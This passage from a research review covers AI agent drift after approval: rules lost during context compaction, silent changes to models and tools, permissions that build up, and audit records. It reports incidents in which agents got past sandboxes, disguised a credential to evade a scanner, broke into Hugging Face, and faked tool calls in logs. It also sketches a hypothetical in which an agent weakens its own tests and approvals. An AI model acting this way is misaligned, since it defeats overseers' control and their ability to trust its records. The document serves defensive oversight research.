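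Chen also had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. These cases include both ordinary compaction and compaction under attack, so 38% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted context, which suggests that length alone was not responsible.

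Chen tested different combinations of the model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failure, not the agent, is a little too strong, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke rules in only 33% of runs with DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 93% for DeepSeek itself. Still, a new host that used a cheaper model for summaries could make the payments agent less safe without changing the agent's own model.

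The 30% figure also depends on how short the summaries are, and Chen deliberately set a tight word limit. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

### Where the rule is stored

Chen then delivered the same company policies to three models by four routes.

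| Where the rule arrived | Rise in violations after compaction | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points | The $500 rule in the exported system prompt |
| User's standing instruction | 50 points | A manager's message in the conversation |
| Memory entry | 45 points | A line loaded from the agent's notes |
| Tool output | 33 points | A policy document the agent opened |

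The system message did better because the harness left it out of the summarising step and put it back whole. The result therefore depends on the harness, and one that summarised the system message along with everything else would not protect it. Claude Code protects its main instruction file in a similar way, by rereading it.

Chen's tests with existing frameworks show that the host's software can greatly affect whether an agent follows its rules. One of AutoGen's context managers keeps only the most recent messages, so it always discarded the early rule, and DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 runs. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 70% of runs, although it had broken none after compaction in Chen's own harness. If the designers put the approval rule in the opening user message instead of the system prompt, an agent exported to AutoGen could pass every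 short test and then lose the rule once the conversation had more messages than the context manager keeps.

### Rules missing from coding agents' summaries

Salle and colleagues studied longer, more realistic tasks. In their main test of rule loss, agents had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The opening user message set three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The agents worked in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness whose summary prompt explicitly includes an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. A language model checked which rules each summary still stated, and its verdicts closely matched a human's on 110 summaries.

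| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone restates it. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Opus and dropped more rules.

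A missing rule did not necessarily lead to a violation. Salle and colleagues caution that cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules cannot explain when agents started to cheat. Their detailed counts support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which cheated before any compaction in 10 of its 12 offending runs, but not for the GPT models, which did so in only 1 of 21.

To test the link directly, the researchers excluded runs in which the agent broke a rule before the first compaction. In the remaining runs, they checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the latest summary omitted it and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary stated it. With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance.

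These rates are far below Chen's, but the two experiments measure different risks. Every run in Chen's test ends with a request to do what the rule forbids. A coding agent may work for hours without a reason to go online. The payments agent falls between these two cases, depending on how often an invoice exceeds $500.

Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also barely changed whether the harness compacted the context early or late, so they were little help in detecting lost rules. An agent that forgets where it was can reread its own files, but those files don't contain a rule that appeared only in conversation. A host that monitored only how many invoices the agent processed correctly could therefore miss the loss of the approval rule.

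Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them. It omitted 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone). In an office, "use the new remittance template" would be a feature requirement, "show me each batch before you send it" a process instruction, and "don't touch the Norwood account" a scope exclusion. The sample included only 39 process instructions, so their true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. With a second judging model, the overall loss rate was higher, at 24.5%, but the broad pattern was the same.

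### Why the retention rates differ

The share of rules that survived compaction ranges from almost none to almost all, both between studies and within them.

| Test | Rules retained |
|---|---|
| Chen, five models, including compaction under attack | 22% |
| Salle and colleagues, program rebuilding | 9% (GPT-5.3-Codex), 41% (GPT-5.4), 83% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 81% |
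| Wang and colleagues, rules inserted into long histories | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues, rules already present in coding tasks | 0.8–28.6%, depending on the method |

Wang and colleagues' 17% is an average over 24 combinations of compaction method and conversation type, with individual results from 0% to 98%. Two of the eight methods write no summary and kept almost no rules, which lowers the average. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98% of rules in research sessions but 6.7% in long chats made by joining many separate conversations. Anthropic's more general prompt kept 26% in the research sessions and 28.3% in the chats.

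Retention also depended on where the rule was stated. In tool-using sessions of 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of rules stated at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Halving the session length raised retention of rules stated at the start to 59%. People normally give a standing rule at the start, where retention was lowest. Stronger wording helped somewhat. With Anthropic's prompt, retention rose from 9% to 24% when the rule began with phrases marking it as important and as applying for the rest of the session.

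Some of the remaining gap comes from what the researchers counted as a rule. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions such as "use metric, not imperial" into unrelated histories, so little linked the instructions to the task being summarised. The constraints in the real coding sessions concerned the task itself, and more than a third were feature requirements. Excluding those requirements lowers retention in these sessions from 81% to 74%. The program-rebuilding figures also include summaries from late in a run, after many rounds in which information was lost, whereas Wang and colleagues compacted each history once.

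Designers therefore cannot use a retention rate from any of these studies. The host can instead continue its trial runs past several compactions and check after each one whether the approval rule is still present.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The harness can preserve rules that the summariser might drop, a method Chen calls constraint pinning. It copies each rule into a separate store that is left out of compaction, then inserts the exact text into the context after every summary. It also checks at each step that the rule is still there. The rules took up about 47 tokens, and with pinning the violation rate returned to 0% for all seven models.

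Pinning did not make the agents refuse legitimate work. In one test, agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted actions, such as a purchase below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was unpinned in an uncompacted context. Recency may help explain the difference. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b followed 73% of rules it had to find in a full history and nearly 100% of rules placed right after a summary. OpenAI has also found that its models recalled instructions less well on long runs, so avoiding compaction would not remove the problem entirely.

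A person or a program still has to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules, and agents then followed 93–96% of them. Retention was lowest, at 88%, for rules about which actions the agent may take, which include the approval rule. The small model reads only users' messages, so it would miss a limit that the agent found in a policy document.

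The labels have to be added before compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* reports that searching for lost rules afterwards by matching typical phrases closed only about half the gap. Many rules are plain statements with no "must" or "never" to search for, such as "The finance manager approves payments above $500." A final check also matters. Versions without one appeared to keep every rule but had dropped an average of 57% of the rules they should have kept.

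A check for missing rules would not catch rules that a summary invents. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), agents occasionally turned a single event into a standing policy, for example by recording one rejected action as a general requirement for approval. Only a small share of summaries contained invented rules, but those rules affected what the agent did next. In an early set of tests, where invented rules were the main error, the agent asked for confirmation in 98% of runs with the invented wording and in 59% when neutral text replaced it. For the payments agent, an unnecessary request usually only wastes time, though a manager who receives enough of them could start approving requests without reading them.

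Pinning also requires a decision about who may change a pinned rule. Suppose the manager raises the limit to $800 in the conversation. If the harness keeps inserting the old text, the agent still sees "$500" after every compaction. If the model may accept changes from the conversation, anyone who can write there can change the limit. When Chen placed a false announcement of a policy change in the recent conversation, violations under pinning rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the rule as one that conversation could not override reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that real updates need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads. The signed supplier list described earlier would be one such channel. The harness would check the signature and then replace the pinned text itself.

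### Rules that have been replaced

Wang and colleagues' list has a related weakness. Their procedure adds new rules and skips duplicates but has no step for removing old rules. After the manager's change, the list could contain both $500 and $800, and the model would have to work out which one applies.

In the simplest test in *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a long text assigns a series of values to one variable, and the model must give the latest one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered almost perfectly when the text contained no earlier values, however long the text was. When earlier values were present, it often failed, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were earlier values of that variable.

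The model had retained the new value. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity at the moment it answered. In a similar test built from conversations about preferences, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 85% even when Qwen answered with an old one.

Their explanation concerns attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context when it produces an answer. They analyse a simplified one-layer model in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention on it. If the current value has score s_c and the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k, then:

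P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

T controls how strongly the model favours higher scores. Each old value adds a positive term to the bottom of the fraction, so the chance of a correct answer falls even when the current value is unchanged. Suppose the current payment limit gets four times as much attention as any one old limit. With one old limit in the context, the chance of using the right one is 4/5, or 80%. With four old limits it is 4/8, or 50%, and with twelve it is 4/16, or 25%.

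Mentioning the old value again can make this worse, even with a clear statement that it no longer applies. When Guo and colleagues moved such a mention closer to the question, Qwen gave the old value 37% of the time, up from 15%. GPT-4o never gave the old value with the mention in either position. A note such as "the limit used to be $500" may therefore be risky with a small model.

Stronger models handle simple replacements well. After 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models a series of changing requirements, some of which overrode or withdrew others, and asked for a decision such as which venue and caterer to book. The models returned the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other responses were unusable, for example because the model ran out of space, and none gave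 a readable decision based on an outdated requirement. This test is the closest to a manager changing the $500 limit, and it suggests that a capable model will usually apply the new limit if both versions are in its context.

Models had much more trouble with long records in which changes depended on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues gave models a warehouse or software-release log of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what one slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In 9 of its 22 failures, Opus reached the response length limit, and in the other 13 it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the researchers supplied the final contents of the slots. A payments agent faces a similar task if it has to work out a supplier's remaining credit from thousands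 of past transactions. It would do better to read the balance from the accounting system.

An agent that manages its own memory may not have both versions available. *Supersede* (2026) tested agents that had to decide what to keep in a limited store. They often discarded the value they later needed or failed to update it, and neither a larger model nor a larger store solved the problem. Training a small model to keep its memory current nearly doubled its accuracy on new cases, though it still made many errors.

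An agent can also accept a change that it should reject. In one task from *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of long policy documents, the handbook names the only two people who may announce an involuntary termination. The task illustrates how an agent can follow a confident message from somebody without that authority, even though the policy is in its context and nobody is attacking it. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends enforcing hard limits outside the model for this reason. If the payments gate reads the current limit from a signed record, it will apply the new $800 limit as soon as the manager signs the change, even if the agent's summary still contains the old $500 limit.

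## Changes after approval and the records that would reveal them

A company approves an agent with a particular combination of model, tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The company knows about some later changes because it made them, as when a manager signs a new payment limit. But each of these components can also change without anyone at the company deciding on it, so the running agent can differ from the tested version while the approval document stays the same.

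### The model behind a stable name

A company that uses a model hosted by a provider requests it by name, and the provider decides which version runs. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one such name, DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An approval that listed `deepseek-chat` would have looked valid throughout, although the tests behind it covered only one release. DeepSeek published the changes in its release notes, so customers could have learned of them.

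A dated name for one fixed version is safer, and five of the nine providers in the study document how to request one. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering is the one in its published safety tests, because the name returned with each answer is the provider's own statement. (One person scored the providers from public documents, and a co-author audited the evidence.) The hosting service Replicate offers a stronger check. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, which lets a customer later confirm that the deployment is identical to the one the customer tested.

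A model can also change without any announcement while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. For more than four months, they recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply, and flagged a change when these shifted far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and none on OpenAI's 19 services. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability.

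No provider confirmed a change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also detected a single step of extra training in laboratory tests, and a change that small may not affect whether an agent asks for approval. But it costs only about 14 cents a year per service, so a host could run it continually and repeat its trial invoices whenever it detects a change. The method works only on services that return probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned them.

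Some changes do affect behaviour that matters for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model had the same name both times, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Tools that change without a new version number

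Many agents get their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) catalogues how 515 of these servers changed between versions. Maintainers rewrote descriptions, added tools and optional inputs, and tightened or loosened limits on what an input may contain. A host can detect all of these changes by storing a fingerprint of each approved definition and checking the current definitions against those fingerprints whenever the agent starts.

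The fingerprint does not cover the code behind the definition. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with every version number fixed. Seven tools stopped giving their original responses, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. A changed response isn't necessarily harmful, but an approval based on the definition and version number would still have appeared valid for all seven.

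ProbeID checks whether a tool still behaves as it did when the host approved it. The host records the tool's responses to a set of test inputs at approval, then later sends a secret selection of those inputs and compares the answers. The researchers tested it on an agent whose tools they had replaced with altered copies. With the check, 9 of 16 tasks received corrupted data, down from 15 without it. The agent's success rate was the same in both cases, so a host that tracked only task completion would have missed the corruption. Two of the altered tools always passed because none of the test inputs triggered their changed behaviour.

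This method is hard to use on a payment tool because every test input is a payment, so the host would need a dummy account. The comparison also covers only what the tool returns, so a tool that paid the right supplier but secretly copied the bank details to someone else would pass the test.

### Memories and permissions that build up

Designers of an agent that resets after each task can reason about one task at a time. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues point out in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that this approach fails once stored information can influence or authorise later actions. For example, a saved password may keep working after its owner meant to withdraw it. Their survey of 435 works found more research on storing and retrieving such information than on governing or repairing it.

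*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the effect in a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and received strategies distilled from its own earlier work. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested the effect of removing a memory built to resemble the product of harmful experience, and found that attacks succeeded much less often without it.

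Memory caused the difference in both experiments, so an approval that listed only the model, prompt and tools would still have appeared valid. The payments agent might save a note that the manager has approved every printing invoice so far, then treat that note as standing approval for the next one.

Permissions also build up, usually because people tire of answering requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can run other commands. The share of users with a rule of this kind was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users rejected 3% of individual permission requests,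 compared with 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

These figures describe people at their own computers, and Anthropic published them to explain a change in its product. Even so, they suggest that an approval stating "the agent asks before it runs commands" would soon be wrong on many machines. Only the settings file would show this. If a clerk at the payments agent's host clicked "don't ask again" on the payment tool, the $500 rule would hold only if the designers had also put it in a separate gate.

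### Instructions that the agent may rewrite

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, who had rejected the agent's code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's follow-up on The Shamblog, reproduces the instruction file that the agent's anonymous operator later supplied. The file contained instructions not to back down and to "champion free speech", and its last lines described the file to the agent as "yours to evolve".

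The operator did not know when those two instructions were added to the file or changed. The maintainer thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction, but he leaves open whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. The only activity logs the maintainer had were the agent's public actions on GitHub. The agent had permission to rewrite its instructions, but the case does not show that it did. Anyone who had approved the original file would have seen the same filename and had no reason to look again. A dated record of who changed each line would have shown who wrote the combative lines and when.

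Edits to agent instruction files are routine. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67.0% of the Claude Code instruction files in its sample had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of edits). The paper does not separate edits by agents from edits by people.

### Small edits that add up

Gertler and colleagues describe a sequence they call progressive envelope degradation, where the envelope is the set of limits that the harness places on an agent. In their example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. A version for the payments agent might be:

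1. The agent edits a test so that a payment with no approval record causes a warning instead of a failure.
2. It gives the tool that reads the supplier list permission to change the list too.
3. It switches off the approval required for changes to the list.

Each step could pass for maintenance. Perhaps the approval system had been slow and the test kept failing, some suppliers' addresses were out of date, and the manager had complained about the number of requests. After the third step, the agent can add a supplier and pay it $500 at a time without involving anyone, and all the tests still pass. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one will see three small edits, but comparing the current version with the approved one makes the loss of control much easier to see.

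Gertler and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical. The closest real case they give is OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which models under evaluation broke out of their isolation. They call it a "partial instance". METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found that agents had shared ways to fake tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such fakes, all small in scale. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but METR did not establish that any had succeeded.

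This is good evidence that agents may interfere with the records of their actions. It does not show an agent weakening its tests, tools and approvals one after another, and Gertler and colleagues cite no case of the complete sequence. The individual steps are feasible, since coding agents already write parts of their own harnesses, but nobody has measured how often the steps occur in sequence.

### Five records for the payments agent

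Gertler and colleagues propose five records that would let an auditor reconstruct such changes. The entries below are invented for the payments agent.

| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What ships | Release 3.1, with a dated model version, the system prompt, fingerprints of four tools, the $500 gate, the sandbox settings and the checks on payments |
| What may change | The supplier list, by a signed update from the finance manager, and the agent's own notes. The gate, the settings file and the model may not change without a new approval |
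| Configuration at run start | Monday, 9:00: release 3.1, Friday's supplier list, approvals on, no other differences from the release |
| Material changes | 10:40: Norwood removed from the supplier list. Requested by purchasing, signed by the finance manager, in force from 10:41, not reversed |
| State at run end | 17:00: as at the start, except for the supplier list. 46 invoices paid, two awaiting approval |

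A change is material if it alters the configuration of any part of the harness, the model paired with it, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The record of a material change gives the old and new values, who or what asked for the change, who authorised it, and how long it was in effect. It does not need to include every model output or tool call.

Bai and colleagues found that safety results depend on the harness, which is why the record made at the start of a run matters. In preliminary tests after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could be over 100 times lower with a production harness and prompt than in its research set-up. That figure applies only to OpenAI's evaluation.

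These records would reveal some of the changes described above better than others. A new permission or an edited instruction file would appear as a difference from the release. A change to the model behind a fixed name would not appear, and neither would a change to a tool's code that left its definition the same. The proposed memory field covers which stores the agent has, how long they last and how compaction works, but not what the agent has written in them, so the payments agent's host should probably also keep a copy of the notes at the start and end of each run.

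Existing products do not produce the full set of records. Gertler and colleagues filled in their template for Claude Code using its public documentation and found that Claude Code does not itself create any of the three run-level records. An investigator could reconstruct part of the history from file differences, session logs and permission events.

### Why a protected log can still be incomplete

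An agent that can switch off an approval may also be able to omit that change from the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log to be append-only, meaning that software can add entries but not alter old ones, and to be stored where the agent cannot write. Both conditions apply Anderson's tamper-proof requirement to records.

Protecting the log preserves the entries that reach it, but does not prove that every change produced an entry or that each entry matches what happened. If the agent paid $900 through a command line that the logging software did not cover, the log would be intact but would omit the payment. If the agent faked a tool call, as in the July incident, the log would preserve the wrong command.

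As a remedy, Gertler and colleagues propose recording each change at the point where it takes effect, then comparing the log with the configuration that separate software observes. Each entry has a sequence number so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The log also has to identify the recorder and list anything the recorder could not observe.

The company's bank statement is an unusually good independent record of payments, and it would expose both the missing $900 payment and a false amount. The company has no comparable record for most configuration changes. If software compares the settings with the log once an hour, an agent could switch off an approval after one check and restore it ten minutes later, before the next. More frequent checks leave less time for such a change to go unnoticed, and a gate that covers every change to the setting would leave none.

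### Evidence attached to each action

The five records describe a run. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a record for each important action, called an action certificate, in a format that stays the same when the agent moves between hosts. For a $900 payment, the software would:

1. decide whether to allow the payment, simulate it first, hold it for approval or block it;
2. open a certificate for it;
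3. record what the agent is relying on, such as a supplier list updated that morning;
4. wait for the manager's approval;
5. record the result and close the certificate.

A blocked payment also gets a closed certificate. An auditor can rerun the decision from the stored evidence, and the software reports a mismatch if the policy has changed since then.

For an exported agent, the most useful part is a field that records how far an approval could have controlled the action. The software on one host can stop a payment until the manager answers, while on another it may only import a record after the money has gone. Both records might contain the word "approved", but the manager could have prevented the payment only on the first host. The field has two other values, one for actions where a different control system enforced the decision and one for actions the host ran without any firm review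 beforehand.

The two proposals would work well together. The harness record would show that somebody switched off approvals at 10:40, and the certificate would show that a payment at 11:05 went ahead without a check that could have stopped it.

Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios, each replayed on four kinds of host, for 96 cases. The system chose the expected decision every time, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules and 37.5% for a single risk score. Without information about where an action's effects would go and whose account it used, accuracy fell to 87.5%, and without the field on how enforceable an approval was, it fell to 91.7%. Removing the fingerprints that protect the records left the decisions unchanged, but auditors could no longer confirm that any record was intact.

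The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang's company wrote the scenarios, the expected answers and the software, and has not released the scenarios. Wang acknowledges that the result shows that the software's decisions closely matched the categories the test was designed to exercise. Every accuracy figure also equals a whole number of scenarios out of 24 (87.5% is 21 of 24), so the test may amount to 24 cases rather than 96. No agent in the test tried to evade the system.

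On average, the hosts supplied 51.6% of the execution records that the system expected, because some hosts report only after the event or not at all. A common certificate format can make these gaps visible, but it can't supply records that a host never made.

### What expert guidance and EU law ask for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents. Under Principle 7, Runtime Assurance, an agent's accumulated state and actions should keep satisfying the properties its developers validated, even as its inputs and surroundings change. Developers should check new information before it enters long-term memory and keep earlier versions they can restore. The organisations that deploy agents should separate sessions and decide in advance when to intervene. Cloud platforms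 should clear each session's memory when it ends. Monitoring for drift must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

This closely matches the problems described above, but expert agreement does not show that the remedy works. To support the principle, the companion report mainly describes companies' products and frameworks, and it gives no figures for how much drift they prevent. It notes that the evidence for its ten principles varies considerably in maturity. Some of the advice also has drawbacks. If the host cleared the payments agent's memory every evening, the agent would lose its useful notes along with any harmful habits.

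The EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. As Gertler and colleagues summarise it, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation of how the components fit together, how the provider tested the system, and which changes the provider planned in advance. Article 12 requires automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime. These duties overlap with the records of what ships, what may change and what did change, but the Act does not prescribe a common format for a harness or require a separate record for each run.

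The duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). There is therefore no record of compliance to show whether the documentation and logs reveal changes in practice. Even once the duties apply, they would probably not cover an agent that pays a company's invoices, because the Act reserves the high-risk category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

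The law is also vague about when a change requires a new assessment. Abraham and Bucknall note that AI rules use terms such as "substantial modification" without clear thresholds for behaviour. They propose a full re-evaluation when a system's capabilities or refusals shift beyond a set amount, updated documentation when its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift, and a logged disclosure whenever the provider changes a component such as the system prompt or tool access. Their threshold values are only illustrations, and providers could learn to make their systems do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere.

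For an agent outside the high-risk category, a contract is a more realistic way to obtain these records. Gertler and colleagues expect adoption to come mainly from buyers who require disclosure before they purchase and from benchmark leaderboards that require it for entry. The payments company could require its model provider to give notice before changing which model version a name refers to, and require its host to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it.

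## Reports from deployed and internal systems

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their own agents breaking limits during internal work and safety tests. These accounts show that such failures happen outside controlled experiments, but are poor evidence of how often they occur. If the payments agent sends $900 without approval once, its designers know that their controls can fail, but not whether this happens in one run in ten or one in a million, because they cannot tell from a single case how many runs went well.

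Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The total counts runs whether or not the model got online, so this rate does not show how often a model that gets online attacks somebody. The review also missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a seventh case among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

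Developers write most of the detailed reports because they hold the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Users can also report failures, as Summer Yue did when an agent deleted her emails, but they seldom have the records to establish the cause. Developers choose what to publish, so readers will probably learn more about failures that developers have found and fixed than about other failures.

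### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw behavior that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction.

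In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark that challenges participants to train a small language model in the fewest steps. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

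The sandbox had contained earlier models partly because they gave up before finding the weakness. Designers therefore could not rely on its past success once they switched to a more persistent model.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It explained this both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together produce an outcome that nobody would approve. Pandey and colleagues found the same weakness in guards that checked disclosures one at a time.

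OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in actual use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
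- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The monitor relies on the user to recognise a false alarm. At OpenAI, that user is an employee who can examine the session. If a similar monitor paused the payments agent on a customer's server, the alert might go to a clerk who lacks the background to judge it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. It did not publish the number of cases or an exact catch rate. Even a high catch rate on a small set would leave much uncertainty. If the safeguards had caught 9 of 10 independent cases, for example, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

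The replays also did not always match the original incidents, because the model sometimes attempted a different action and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the safeguards would probably do less well against an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The severity ratings also deserve some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop in its environment. The command did no damage because it timed out, but the same command on a company's accounting server could have been serious.

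OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gave no false-alarm rate.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that report, its security staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found flaws in software that their sandboxes shared, used the software to exchange messages, and got online.

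Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI says the scorer did not check for this.

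OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the evaluations without several safeguards that its customers' agents have. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, the production system prompts, and a second model that reviews risky tool calls. OpenAI also monitored the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but had not extended this monitoring to the evaluations. The main remaining control was sandbox isolation, which depended on the shared software having no exploitable flaws.

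OpenAI had several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff traced a June 27 security alert to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to the shared software. They repaired the software, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had traced one a week earlier.

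OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring of these behaviours during the investigation, so this incident is an easier test than a new one would be. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run, and nobody did on June 27. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

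### How much of the control was in the harness

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt for Codex could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of the baseline, which used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI normally uses to evaluate research models. Elsewhere in the technical report, OpenAI attributes a more than 100-fold drop to the ChatGPT harness, so it is not entirely clear which product's software OpenAI tested.

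The result suggests that much of the control lay outside the model. Changing the harness and prompt does not change the model's training, so a difference this large must come from the harness and prompt themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, was also available to customers with more safeguards. A company that exported an agent built on such a model but replaced the production prompt with two sentences of its own might lose most of the restraint seen in the product.

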